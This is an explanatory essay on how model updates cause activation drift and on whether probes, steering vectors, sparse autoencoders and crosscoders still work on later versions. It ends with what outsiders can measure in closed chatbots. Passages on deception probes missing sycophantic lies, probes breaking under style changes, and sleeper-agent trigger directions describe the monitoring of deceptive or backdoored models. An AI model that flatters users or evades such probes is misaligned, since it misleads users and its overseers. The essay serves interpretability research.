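Some kinds of training change far more of a model's weights than others. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the published weights of open models before and after each stage of post-training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

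The share of its activations that stayed the same could be lower than 86%, because each activation depends on a whole row of weights and the changed weights were spread fairly evenly over nearly all of the model's weight matrices. In the toy example, training changed only two of the four weights, but both activations changed.

The share of unchanged weights also depends on rounding. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, traced it to bfloat16, a compact number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number above 1 that bfloat16 can store is about 1.008, so an update that would raise a weight from 1 to 1.001 leaves it at 1. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the model performed identically but no weights stayed unchanged. Reinforcement learning had been producing updates too small for bfloat16 to record.

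Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the representations of models that had reached similar accuracy on a new task through either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. On random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the task, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. Their similarity measure, a variant of CKA, counts only pairs of texts that are close neighbours in both versions of the model, so it can't detect a rotation either. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) points out that a common method of reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a direction found before training will stay the same.

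The difference seems to come from whose answers the model learns from. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers, which it was already fairly likely to give, so it doesn't have to change much. In the supervised training, the model had to imitate answers it was given, and those for the mathematics and science tasks came from other models (DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o).

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation on science questions with two more methods. One trained the model only on its own correct answers, without penalising mistakes, and behaved like reinforcement learning. The other used good and bad examples from outside sources and behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues found the same pattern in the weights. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while a form of preference training on unfamiliar data left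 only about 7% unchanged.

Cursor's frequent updates use answers from the current model, which should help limit drift. OpenAI uses both kinds of training but hasn't published the proportions, so outsiders can't tell which result applies better to ChatGPT.

Training on a narrow subject can also affect activations for unrelated text. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models with narrow training, for example on risky financial advice or false facts about baking. They ran ordinary web text through each model before and after training and averaged the change in activations over the first five tokens. They then translated the average change into words. For the baking model, the top words included "Culinary", even though the text wasn't about food.

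Amplifying the average change in internal representations and adding it back into a model made its answers resemble its training data. With this change added, a model trained to express a love of cats responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by writing about "cozy cat coffee." An automated investigator based on GPT-5 identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well with these clues as by questioning the models.

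Such a shift could mislead a probe even on sentences unrelated to the update. If every activation vector moves by v, the probe's score, w·h + b, changes by w·v, but CKA would not detect the shift. Most of the effect went away, however, when Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the training data. Companies usually train chatbots on a broad mixture of data, so chatbot updates may not leave such clear traces.

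### Seven updates in a row

Each of these comparisons covers a single round of further training. A chatbot retrained weekly would go through about fifty rounds a year, and its total drift would depend on how the changes combine.

Suppose update j moves the activations for some input by vⱼ. After t updates, the total squared drift is

‖v₁ + v₂ + … + vₜ‖² = Σ ‖vⱼ‖² + 2 Σ vᵢ·vⱼ

where the last sum covers every pair of different updates. If each update moves the activations by 10% of their original length in the same direction, 52 updates move them by 520%. If the updates are all at right angles to each other, the pair terms are zero and the total is √52 × 10%, or about 72%. If later updates tend to reverse earlier ones, the total is smaller still.

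Wu measured this over seven updates to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Each update taught the model to produce the correct forms of words in a new language, in the order Northern Sami, Navajo, Armenian, Gulf Arabic, Albanian, Macedonian and Amharic, with 5,000 examples per language. Wu compared three ways of making the updates:

- Changing only the lookup table, which stores a list of numbers for short sequences of tokens.
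- Training one adapter (a compact set of extra weights added to the model's own) and continuing to train the same adapter on each new language.
- Training a new adapter for each language and merging it permanently into the model's weights.

After each update, Wu ran the same 128 mathematics problems and 64 programming problems through the model and measured how far the activations just before the output had moved from the original. For mathematics, the relative distances were:

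| After update | Lookup table | Same adapter | New adapter each time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 46% | 45% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 52% |
| 5 | 26% | 67% | 76% |
| 7 | 26% | 97% | 64% |

One round of training on Northern Sami moved the activations for mathematics problems by 45% with both adapter methods. The drift on programming problems was smaller but grew similarly, from 25% to 39% with the same adapter and from 25% to 35% with new ones.

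The updates partly cancelled each other in every case. For mathematics, the final squared drift was 56% of the sum of the seven squared changes with the same adapter, 40% with new adapters and 15% with the lookup table. The figure would have been 100% if the updates had been at right angles to each other. Cancellation slowed the drift in the adapter methods, and with the lookup table it kept the total drift from growing after the first update.

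Activations can change a lot from one version to the next even when their total distance from the original model stays stable. Based on Wu's figures, a typical single update to the lookup table moved the activations by about 26%, the same as all seven updates together. The typical single update moved them by about 49% with the same adapter and 38% with new ones. Someone who fits a probe to version 5 and uses it on version 6 has to deal with one of these changes, even if both versions are equally far from the original model.

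The amount of drift also depended on the inputs. Wu took test questions from each of the first six languages and measured how far the model's activations on them had moved since it learned that language. The average was 39% for the lookup table and 38% for the single adapter, although the table had caused much less drift than the adapter on mathematics. Questions in the older languages used some of the table entries that training on later languages rewrote. A psycholinguist who wants to know how an update affects her study should therefore measure drift on her own sentences.

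This is one experiment with one order of languages and one random seed. In an earlier run with a somewhat different set-up, Llama-3-8B also drifted least on mathematics with a lookup table and most with a single adapter. But seven rounds of narrow training on word forms are not much like seven updates to ChatGPT, and a broader mix of training data might cause less drift on unrelated inputs.

It also matters where each update starts. In Wu's experiments, every update continued from the previous version. If a company trains each version separately from the same base model, the changes don't build up. If each version differed from the base by 10%, in directions at right angles to each other, any two versions would differ by about 14%, however many releases separated them. OpenAI hasn't said which method it uses.

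### Lost, or just not expressed?

A model that answers worse after an update may have lost the knowledge or just stopped expressing it. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, proposed a way to tell these apart. After training a network on a new task, they fitted a fresh linear classifier to its activations for an old task and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier fitted before the new training. If the fresh classifier does as well as the earlier one, the information is still in the activations, even if the network itself now does worse on the old task.

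Research has found that networks often lose little information from their internal representations when trained further, even without special protection against forgetting. A poor result from a linear classifier is harder to interpret than a good one, because the information may be gone or may have taken a form the classifier can't read.

The last step of a language model shows how representations can drift without affecting the answers. The model computes a score for each token by multiplying the final activations h by a list of numbers u that belongs to that token. If training leaves those lists alone, as it did in Wu's experiments, the gap between the scores of tokens A and B changes by

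(u_A − u_B) · (h′ − h)

The effect of drift on the model's answer depends on the drift's direction as well as its size. In the toy example, h′ − h is (−0.4, 0.1). If u_A − u_B is (1, 4), the gap changes by −0.4 + 0.4 = 0, so the drift has no effect on the choice between A and B. If u_A − u_B is (1, 0), the gap shrinks by 0.4, which could be enough to change the answer.

Total drift is accordingly a poor guide to forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tested several possible predictors in a small image-recognition experiment. The size of the change in activations explained 52% to 55% of the variation in how much the networks forgot. A measure based only on outputs explained 96%. This was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities on the new task,

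KL = Σ p_old(y) log [p_old(y) / p_new(y)]

which is zero if the two versions give every answer y the same probability and grows as they diverge. In their experiments with language models, the same measure explained 71%.

Drift can be more informative about forgetting when it is measured on the relevant inputs. Across six languages and three training methods, Wu found a rank correlation of 0.85 between how far the activations for a language's test questions had moved and how much worse the model had become at predicting their answers. The correlation was 0.71 for Llama-3-8B. Drift on mathematics and programming problems didn't predict this forgetting.

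Wu also had the original model and the three final versions solve the 128 mathematics problems. The scores changed dramatically, from 71 correct to as few as 32 and as many as 94. But the program that marked the answers also counted a problem as wrong if it couldn't find a final answer. Subtraction gives the number of answers that it could read and that were actually wrong:

| Version | Correct | No readable final answer | Readable but wrong |
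| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 71 | 56 | 1 |
| Lookup table | 68 | 59 | 1 |
| Same adapter | 32 | 96 | 0 |
| New adapter each time | 94 | 33 | 1 |

Nearly all the variation comes from whether the program found an answer. Wu attributes this at least as much to changes in how the models format their answers and when they stop writing as to changes in mathematical ability. This resembles GPT-4's apparent decline at programming in 2023, which disappeared when researchers removed the extra text around its code.

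The version with the single adapter also became better at predicting the text of correct worked solutions, even though its own score fell by more than half. This suggests that it retained some of the mathematics it seemed to have lost, but doesn't prove it. Predicting a given solution one token at a time is easier than producing one, and some of the unreadable answers may have come from problems that the model couldn't solve.

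## Does a probe fitted to one version still work on the next?

Suppose that, along one direction, a model's activations for true statements average +2 and those for false statements average −2. They vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe that reads this direction, with its threshold at 0, gets 97.7% of statements right. An update then rotates the line between the two averages by an angle θ. Along the old direction the averages are now only 2 cos θ and −2 cos θ, so the old probe's accuracy is

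Φ(2 cos θ)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. The table shows this case and some others, along with what refitting would recover.

| What the update does | Old probe | Old direction, new threshold | New probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Rotates the direction by 30° | 95.8% | 95.8% | 97.7% |
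| Rotates it by 60° | 84.1% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| Rotates it by 90° | 50% | 50% | 97.7% |
| Shifts both classes by 2 along the direction | 75% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Rotates by 60° and shifts both classes by 2 along the old direction | 57.9% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| Halves the distance between the classes | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

After the shift, the false statements are centred on the old threshold, so the probe gets half of them wrong and almost all of the true ones right.

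The old probe scores 84.1% both when the direction turns by 60° and when the classes move closer together. If the direction has turned, the model distinguishes true from false as well as ever, and the probe is out of date. If the classes have moved closer together, the model has lost some of the distinction. Telling these cases apart requires fitting a new probe.

### Re-testing a probe

To check a probe on a new version, a researcher needs the old probe, some labelled statements and the new version's activations. She keeps some of the statements for scoring only, and then does the following:

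1. She applies the old probe unchanged.
2. She keeps the probe's direction w but refits its threshold b.
3. She refits the whole probe.
4. She runs a control task, which uses labels unrelated to the property.
5. She adds the direction to the new version's activations, or removes it, and sees whether the answers change.

If the old probe scores as well as before, it still works on statements of this kind. If the score recovers with a new threshold, the activations have shifted along the probe's direction. If it recovers only with a new probe, the direction has changed. An update can cause both changes, as in the sixth row of the table, where a new threshold recovers 26 points and a new probe recovers another 14.

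If even the new probe does badly, she should try the other layers before concluding that the model has lost the information.

Scoring a probe on statements it wasn't trained on matters because a probe has thousands of adjustable numbers and can usually fit a few hundred training statements perfectly, even if their labels are random.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to check whether a probe could score well by memorising its inputs. The researcher could assign each city at random to group A or group B, fit a probe to the groups, and test it on new sentences about the same cities. If this probe does nearly as well as the truth probe, the truth probe may owe its score to memorising cities. She can also train a classifier on the words alone to see how much of the score depends on the model's activations.

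The last step is to test whether the model's answers depend on the probe's direction. If adding that direction to the model's activations changes the answers no more than adding a random vector of the same length, the researcher has no evidence that they do. She should test the old direction as well as the new one, because a direction can lose its effect on the answers even when the probe still makes accurate predictions from it.

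### Truth, harm and deception

Du and colleagues made the main comparison for truthfulness, using Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version. They tested each probe on a dataset it hadn't been fitted to. Across six datasets, the probe fitted to the base model classified 81% to 99% of statements correctly when applied to Instruct. Instruct's own probe did better on three datasets and worse on the other three, and the two probes' accuracy never differed by more than 3.8 percentage points.

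The unchanged base probe's accuracy on statements about cities rose from 81% in the base model to 96% in Instruct. Post-training apparently made those statements easier to separate.

The base model's truth direction also still affected Instruct's answers. Du and colleagues added or subtracted it to push Instruct's verdict from "false" to "true" or the reverse. This produced 66% to 90% of the largest possible change, compared with 62% to 88% for Instruct's own direction.

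The most thorough test of reuse concerns harmful requests. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes to four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model made by DeepSeek. DeepSeek had made the reasoning model by distillation, training the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger R1 model.

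The prompts came from XSTest, a set in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. One safe prompt is a question about how to kill a Python process. The values below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Old probe, base model | Old probe, successor | New probe, successor |
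| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
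| | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The old probes' AUC fell by at most 0.011. New probes did better than old ones in all eight cases, but only by 0.006 to 0.033. On a second set of prompts, from the OR-Bench benchmark, the old probes' AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

A rotation of 30° does little damage in the worked example too. If the distance between two round classes is d′ times their spread, then AUC = Φ(d′/√2), and rotation by θ reduces d′ to d′ cos θ. Based on the angles for the distilled models, the old probes should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation that a new probe finds, but they kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, where it doesn't affect the probe's output, but calls this pattern exploratory.

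Directions that Tsatsos built from irrelevant labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", turned about as far under distillation as the safety direction did. Tsatsos left out models trained by reinforcement learning alone as too easy a test, because they had hardly changed (the cosine similarity between old and new activations was at least 0.9998).

AUC, however, depends only on how the prompts rank, so shifting every score by the same amount leaves it unchanged. In the worked example, the shift that cuts accuracy to 75% has no effect on AUC. The scores may have shifted in a similar way here. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts in the base models, and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. Someone using such a probe to block requests would have noticed the update, even though the AUC barely changed.

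The probes beat a word-based classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, but by only 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench. A probe can keep working after an update and still partly measure the wrong thing, in this case how alarming a request sounds.

Researchers already fit truth probes to one version of a model and reuse them on later versions. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes fitting probes to an unmodified model using 1,600 statements and keeping only the layers with an AUC of at least 0.95 on the training data. The probes were then checked for generalisation before being applied to fine-tuned checkpoints. To interpret a fall in the scores on a later checkpoint, a researcher would also need probes fitted to that checkpoint.

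Deception is harder to track than the truth of simple statements. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes fitted to any of five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B worked on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies. In base models, the directions for sycophancy and for the other kinds of truth were more alike, and probes carried over between them better, so post-training seems to have made the directions less alike. After an update, a truth probe could therefore still work on facts about cities but fail to detect that a chatbot had begun to flatter its users.

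*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that deception probes fitted only to plainly worded examples failed after trivial changes in style. Adding four styles to the training examples produced probes that also worked on styles outside that set. The experiment varied the style rather than the model version, but updates often change a chatbot's style, and that alone could make a probe fail on a new version.

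Probes transfer less reliably for some kinds of knowledge. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) fitted probes to base models' guesses about countries, occupations and people, on topics that chat models usually refuse to discuss. They then used these probes to predict what the chat models would say if tricked into answering. For many attributes, the probes worked about as well as ones fitted to the chat models, but they often did much worse for political figures and invented names. The chat model's guesses may differ from the base model's, so a bad prediction doesn't prove that the direction the probe uses has moved.

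### Steering

A probe only has to separate two groups, but a steering vector has to produce the right effect in later layers. The two can transfer very differently, as Du and colleagues' experiments on refusal show. The base model's refusal direction had little effect on Instruct, whether added or removed. Adding it made Instruct refuse 8% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for Instruct's own direction. Adding the same base direction to a version with only supervised fine-tuning made it refuse 85%, so a steering vector can work on one successor of a base model and fail on another.

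The training method may explain some of this. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught three models to refuse in three different ways. Training on written reasoning about why a request was safe or unsafe produced a distinct kind of refusal computation in all three models. The models' architecture also affected how reliably their refusals could be steered. A company that changes its safety training may therefore invalidate a refusal vector without changing its base model.

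Steering vectors that improve mathematics transfer partially between versions of a model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that vectors trained on instruction-tuned or mathematics versions of Qwen and Llama models gave the base models 28% to 74% of the improvement they got from their own vectors. These transfers went from a later model to an earlier one, so they don't show how well an old vector works after an update.

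### Sparse autoencoders

A probe looks for one property that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into many features without needing labels, and researchers then work out what each feature stands for. It is a small network that encodes an activation vector h and rebuilds it:

z = TopK(E(h − c) + e)

ĥ = Dz + c

E and D are grids of fitted numbers, and c and e are constants. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, so ĥ is a sum of a few of these directions. The autoencoders that Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained for *Feature Drift* had 65,536 features, with 100 active at a time.

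Autoencoders take far more compute to train than probes, so reusing them saves more. The first well-known test was Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues' *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024). They replaced one layer's activations in the chat version of Mistral-7B with an autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the model predicted text. Replacing the activations with zeros raised the model's prediction loss from 1.70 to 10.37. Using the base model's autoencoder instead avoided 98.85% of that increase, and using one trained on the chat model avoided 99.01%.

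These percentages overstate how well both autoencoders work, because zeros are an unrealistically bad substitute, as Kissane and colleagues acknowledge. The autoencoders differed more in the share of variance they explained, 61% against 69%.

The method failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat weights are unusually different. It also failed on a few extremely large activations, mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. These were less than 1% of activations, but they caused errors that spread through the later layers. For Mistral, training the old autoencoder on another 5 million tokens made it about as good as a new one trained on 800 million.

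In Gemma's next generation, an autoencoder transferred better from the base model to the chat model. According to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), an autoencoder for the base version of Gemma 2 2B added 0.863 to the base model's loss and 0.886 to the chat model's.

Galichin and colleagues tested six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Switching from web text to chat conversations raised the variance that the base autoencoders failed to explain by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2–3%. A researcher who tested an old autoencoder on a new model with new text could easily attribute the whole increase to the model, even though most of it came from the text.

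The base and chat models can activate different features even when reconstruction is good. Galichin and colleagues selected the tokens whose activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 between the two models, about one token in seven. For these tokens, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got ratios between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model activates 100 features and 50 of those are active in both, the ratio is 50/150, or 0.33.

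One study uses the term "feature drift" for cases where two versions of a model share a list of features but use them on different occasions. It identified the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and the two sets had only five in common. A direction built from the chat model's set could switch off most of the chat model's refusals, but one built from the base model's set mostly could not. A finding such as "feature 4,000 responds to harmful requests" might therefore fail to replicate on the next version, even if the autoencoder still reconstructs activations well.

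Similarly, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that activations stayed closely aligned even after substantial fine-tuning, yet some features switched on or off. An autoencoder treats a feature as inactive below a cutoff, so a small change in the activations can push a feature across it.

Companies reuse autoencoders too. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained one with about 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's base model and applied it to conversations with post-trained versions.

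### Methods that compare two versions directly

Researchers can also fit one instrument to two versions at once. Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced the best-known tool of this kind, the crosscoder, in 2024. It is a sparse autoencoder that takes in both models' activations for the same text and learns one list of features for the two. Each feature j has a single strength fⱼ for a given input but a separate direction in each model:

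ĥ_base = Σ fⱼ dⱼ,base + c_base

ĥ_chat = Σ fⱼ dⱼ,chat + c_chat

A feature whose direction has length zero in the base model seems to exist only in the chat model. Lindsey's group took this as a sign that fine-tuning had introduced the concept. Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) that the method used to train the crosscoder can also produce such features artificially.

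The original crosscoder keeps the number of active features low by charging a penalty for each one, in proportion to its strength and the total length of its two directions. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and accounts for 1.0 unit of the chat model's activations and 0.4 of the base model's. If the crosscoder gives it a direction of length a, the squared error plus a penalty of 0.8 per unit of length is

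chat: (1 − a)² + 0.8a, smallest at a = 0.6

base: (0.4 − a)² + 0.8a, smallest at a = 0

The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model also has it, at 40% of the strength. Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage.

Minder and colleagues call the other artefact Latent Decoupling. The crosscoder may describe one shared concept with two features, one for each model. The penalty doesn't discourage this, because it is the same whether the two directions belong to one feature or two. The researchers found pairs of "base-only" and "chat-only" features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

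To detect both problems, they developed Latent Scaling. For each supposedly new feature, they find the scaling factor that best fits it to the base model's activations and divide this by the factor that best fits it to the chat model's. The ratio is near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared one; in the example above it is 0.4. Repeating the calculation separately on what the crosscoder reconstructs and what it misses shows which artefact is responsible.

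Most of the 3,176 "chat-only" features in their original-style crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B failed this test. They then trained another crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and does not penalize length. Features compete for a limited number of places, so duplicates are wasteful. Most of the second crosscoder's chat-only features passed.

These features also affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and compared its predictions with the real chat model's. Near the start of the answer, the half of the features that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap in predictions, and the other half closed 6%. One of the new features responded to false statements by the user, and another to questions about the model's own feelings.

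Over whole answers, the part of the activations that the corrected crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the part it captured. The crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model uses in new situations, so its results remain compatible with Galichin and colleagues' explanation of refusal.

*SAE on activation differences* describes a simpler alternative, which is to train an autoencoder on h′ − h, the change in activations from one version to the other. This avoids sorting features into shared and exclusive ones. Researchers have used this method to find features linked to particular changes in behaviour, but the results are preliminary.

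Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained one autoencoder on pooled activations from a small Qwen model and all its later checkpoints, so each numbered feature refers to the same direction in every checkpoint. Over 13 checkpoints of training on mathematics, about ten features changed substantially, mostly in late layers, and the ones that grew stronger mainly concerned formatting. Adding the strengthened features to the original model raised its score from 5% to 19% when answers had to be correctly formatted, compared with 17.5% for the fully trained model. The share of right answers in any format changed much less.

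All three methods need activations from both versions for the same text. A researcher who saved only her probe and its scores can still test the probe on a new version, but she can't train a crosscoder unless she can also run the old version. For a deployed chatbot, researchers also have to extend or retrain the pooled autoencoder when a new version wasn't in the pool.

### How long a finding lasts

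Some findings about a model's internals seem to survive further training better than others. Old probes for simple truths and harmful requests did almost as well as new ones even after heavy retraining, which suggests that these directions can be reused after a check. Drift seems to make findings about refusal, sycophantic lies, thresholds and lists of active features short-lived.

Most of these tests cover only one step, from a base model to a successor, but rotations can add up over many updates. If each of ten updates (about a year's worth for ChatGPT) turned the direction by 30°, always at right angles to the earlier turns, the cosine between the first and last directions would be (cos 30°)¹⁰, or 0.24. The old probe's accuracy in the worked example would fall to 68%. If each version instead started from the same base model, any two versions would be only two such turns apart, and the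 probe's accuracy would be 93%.

It makes sense for researchers who can read the activations to try the old probe first and refit it if necessary. Testing and refitting each take only a few hundred labelled examples. Jacobs was right that a probe's readings on one version may not carry over to the next, but a claim such as "this model represents truth along a line" can still be true even if the line moves.

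A new base model is a bigger obstacle. Tsatsos cites work at Anthropic on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Directions that detected the trigger worked across models with different hidden goals, but only if the models shared a base model. To reuse a probe on a different model, researchers can try to learn a mapping from one model's activations to the other's. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), probes transferred from a 70-million-parameter model to a 160-million-parameter one worked reasonably well on most datasets, but those for programming code and human languages failed until the researchers refitted the probes.

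## What can be learned about a closed chatbot's knowledge from outside?

OpenAI hides ChatGPT's activations from outside researchers, and it may also replace the model's weights. Jacobs separated these two obstacles in 2023, raising the problem of changing weights "even if the model were able to be inspected". Freezing the weights, or finding a probe that survived every update, would remove only the second obstacle, because a researcher can't use a probe without reading the model's activations.

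In *Revisiting generative AI in psycholinguistics*, Jacobs repeats the complaint that ChatGPT gives its users "no embeddings, no logits". Embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens inside a model, and logits are the raw scores the model converts into probabilities.

### Which research aims a closed model can serve

Besides the credit assignment problem, Michaelov and colleagues describe two problems with closed models. The versioning problem is that the model behind a name may change or disappear. The information restriction problem is that the product returns too little information, often only text. The table gives their verdicts on six research aims, with an example of each.

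| Aim | Illustration | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existence proof | Showing that some system can pass a bar exam | Yes | Yes |
| Producing solutions that people can check | Finding a mathematical proof | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation | Measuring a model's accuracy on a grammar test | Only in principle, after dealing with versioning | Yes |
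| Comparison | Finding out which of two models is better at grammar | Only in principle, after dealing with versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
| Behavioural interpretability | Explaining the scores by the models' size or training data | Only in principle, after dealing with all three problems | Yes |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Finding the activations that produce the answers | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

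The verdicts apply only to findings that are meant to hold for a model's later behaviour too. A record of what ChatGPT answered in the first week of June stays accurate even if OpenAI changes the model in July.

The first two aims differ more than the table shows. Anyone can check a proof without the model that found it, but an existence proof about behaviour is harder to check once the model is gone. Suppose a researcher reports that a chatbot gave a user dangerous advice, and the company has since withdrawn that version. Readers have only her transcript, and they must trust that she didn't leave out any part of the conversation that provoked the answer.

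The verdict on evaluation seems slightly too strict, because some results barely change between versions. GPT-4's scores on the medical exam, for example, barely changed in 2023. A researcher who finds the same pattern in five successive versions of ChatGPT has decent evidence for a general claim about the product, even though OpenAI replaced each version. But she has to collect the answers while each version is running, and if the pattern appears in only one of the five, she may never find out why.

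The best reason to study closed chatbots is that they are the ones people use. Michaelov and colleagues accept that research on how AI affects individuals and society should generally examine deployed systems. A psychologist who wants to know whether ChatGPT changes its users' opinions should test ChatGPT rather than a Llama model on her own computer. The credit assignment problem also matters much less for this kind of study. Users get the hidden system prompt and the filters along with the language model, so she wants to measure the effect of the whole product. The versioning problem remains, because her results may not apply to people who use ChatGPT next year.

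Better performance is a weaker argument for using closed models. Michaelov and colleagues reply that nobody should choose a closed model on its reported performance alone, because outsiders can't reliably compare it with others. They accept using one as a rough upper baseline, as translation researchers have long used Google Translate. But a researcher studying an ability that only the strongest closed models have can't switch to an open one. She can show that the ability exists but will have trouble explaining it.

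### Asking a model and measuring it

Without activations, researchers have to infer what a model knows from what it puts out. They can ask it questions, or, if the service returns probabilities, they can measure how strongly it expects a particular word. Psycholinguists usually express this as surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | context)

Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 20% after "The keys to the cabinet", and gives "is" 5%. Their surprisals are 2.3 and 4.3 bits, so the grammatical verb is 2 bits less surprising to the model. Adding up the surprisals of all the words in a sentence gives a score for the sentence. Surprisal is popular partly because people tend to read surprising words more slowly, so researchers can compare a model's surprisals with reading times.

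Asking the model which verb is correct might seem to be an easier way to get the same information. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested whether it is. They used three open-weight Flan-T5 models, the largest with 3 billion parameters, and three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. Each model did four tasks:

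- Predicting the last word of a sentence, using 384 simple statements of fact and 222 news items from March 2023, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training.
- Choosing the more plausible of two last words in 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview".
- Judging whether a single sentence is good English, for example "Every child have studied".
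- Choosing the better of two sentences, such as that one and "Every child has studied".

For each task, Hu and Levy first measured the probabilities of the words or sentences directly. They then prompted the model with the task as a question or instruction, in three different wordings. If a model could report its own probabilities perfectly, both methods would give the same result.

Direct measurement nearly always gave better scores than prompting, but the smallest Flan-T5 model predicted last words best when given an instruction, and two of the OpenAI models did relatively well when asked to choose between two words. Models that scored above chance on the grammar questions did better when shown two sentences side by side than when shown one alone. The two methods agreed less as the question moved further from plain word prediction.

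Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about grammar doesn't show that the model lacks the grammatical knowledge, because the question also tests the ability to answer questions. This matters because linguists have based large claims on such answers. Roni Katzir, for instance, asked ChatGPT to compare two English sentences and then argued that language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition.

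Katzir argues that a model's failures reflect what it knows, because its probabilities are fully determined by its weights and the text so far. A tired or hurried person, by contrast, can make a mistake and correct it given more time. Hu and Levy respond that the probabilities a model assigns to sentences are a natural measure of its knowledge, while its answers to questions measure its performance. They point out that adding worked examples to the prompt, or letting the model write out its reasoning, can correct its errors. Narayanan and Kapoor drew much the same distinction between GPT-4's abilities and its behaviour.

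Hu and Levy tried only three wordings and gave the models no worked examples. Such examples might have brought the two measurements closer together. They left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not return probabilities for chat models at the time, so the size of the gap in a current chatbot is unknown. OpenAI has since withdrawn the three of its models that they tested, so outsiders can now exactly rerun only the Flan-T5 half of the experiment.

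Even for the questions in this experiment, Hu and Levy compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as answers, which can reveal a slight preference for one of them. Someone who types the question into ChatGPT sees only the answer, not the probabilities.

If a closed chatbot is updated during a study, a change in its answers is hard to interpret. Suppose a chatbot judged 90% of a psycholinguist's sentences correctly in May and 75% in July. The new version may assign higher probabilities to ungrammatical sentences than the old one did, or further training may only have changed how it answers questions about grammar. She can't tell which from the text of the answers alone, but she could begin to separate these explanations if she had sentence probabilities from both versions.

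### Which services return probabilities

Access to token probabilities has depended on the provider and the year. According to Hu and Levy, OpenAI stopped providing probabilities for arbitrary tokens from one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted their paper. OpenAI later provided probabilities for the most likely tokens from some chat models, but not from GPT-6 Astra. Most of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter provided none. Michaelov and colleagues add that providers of closed models don't explain how they calculate the probabilities.

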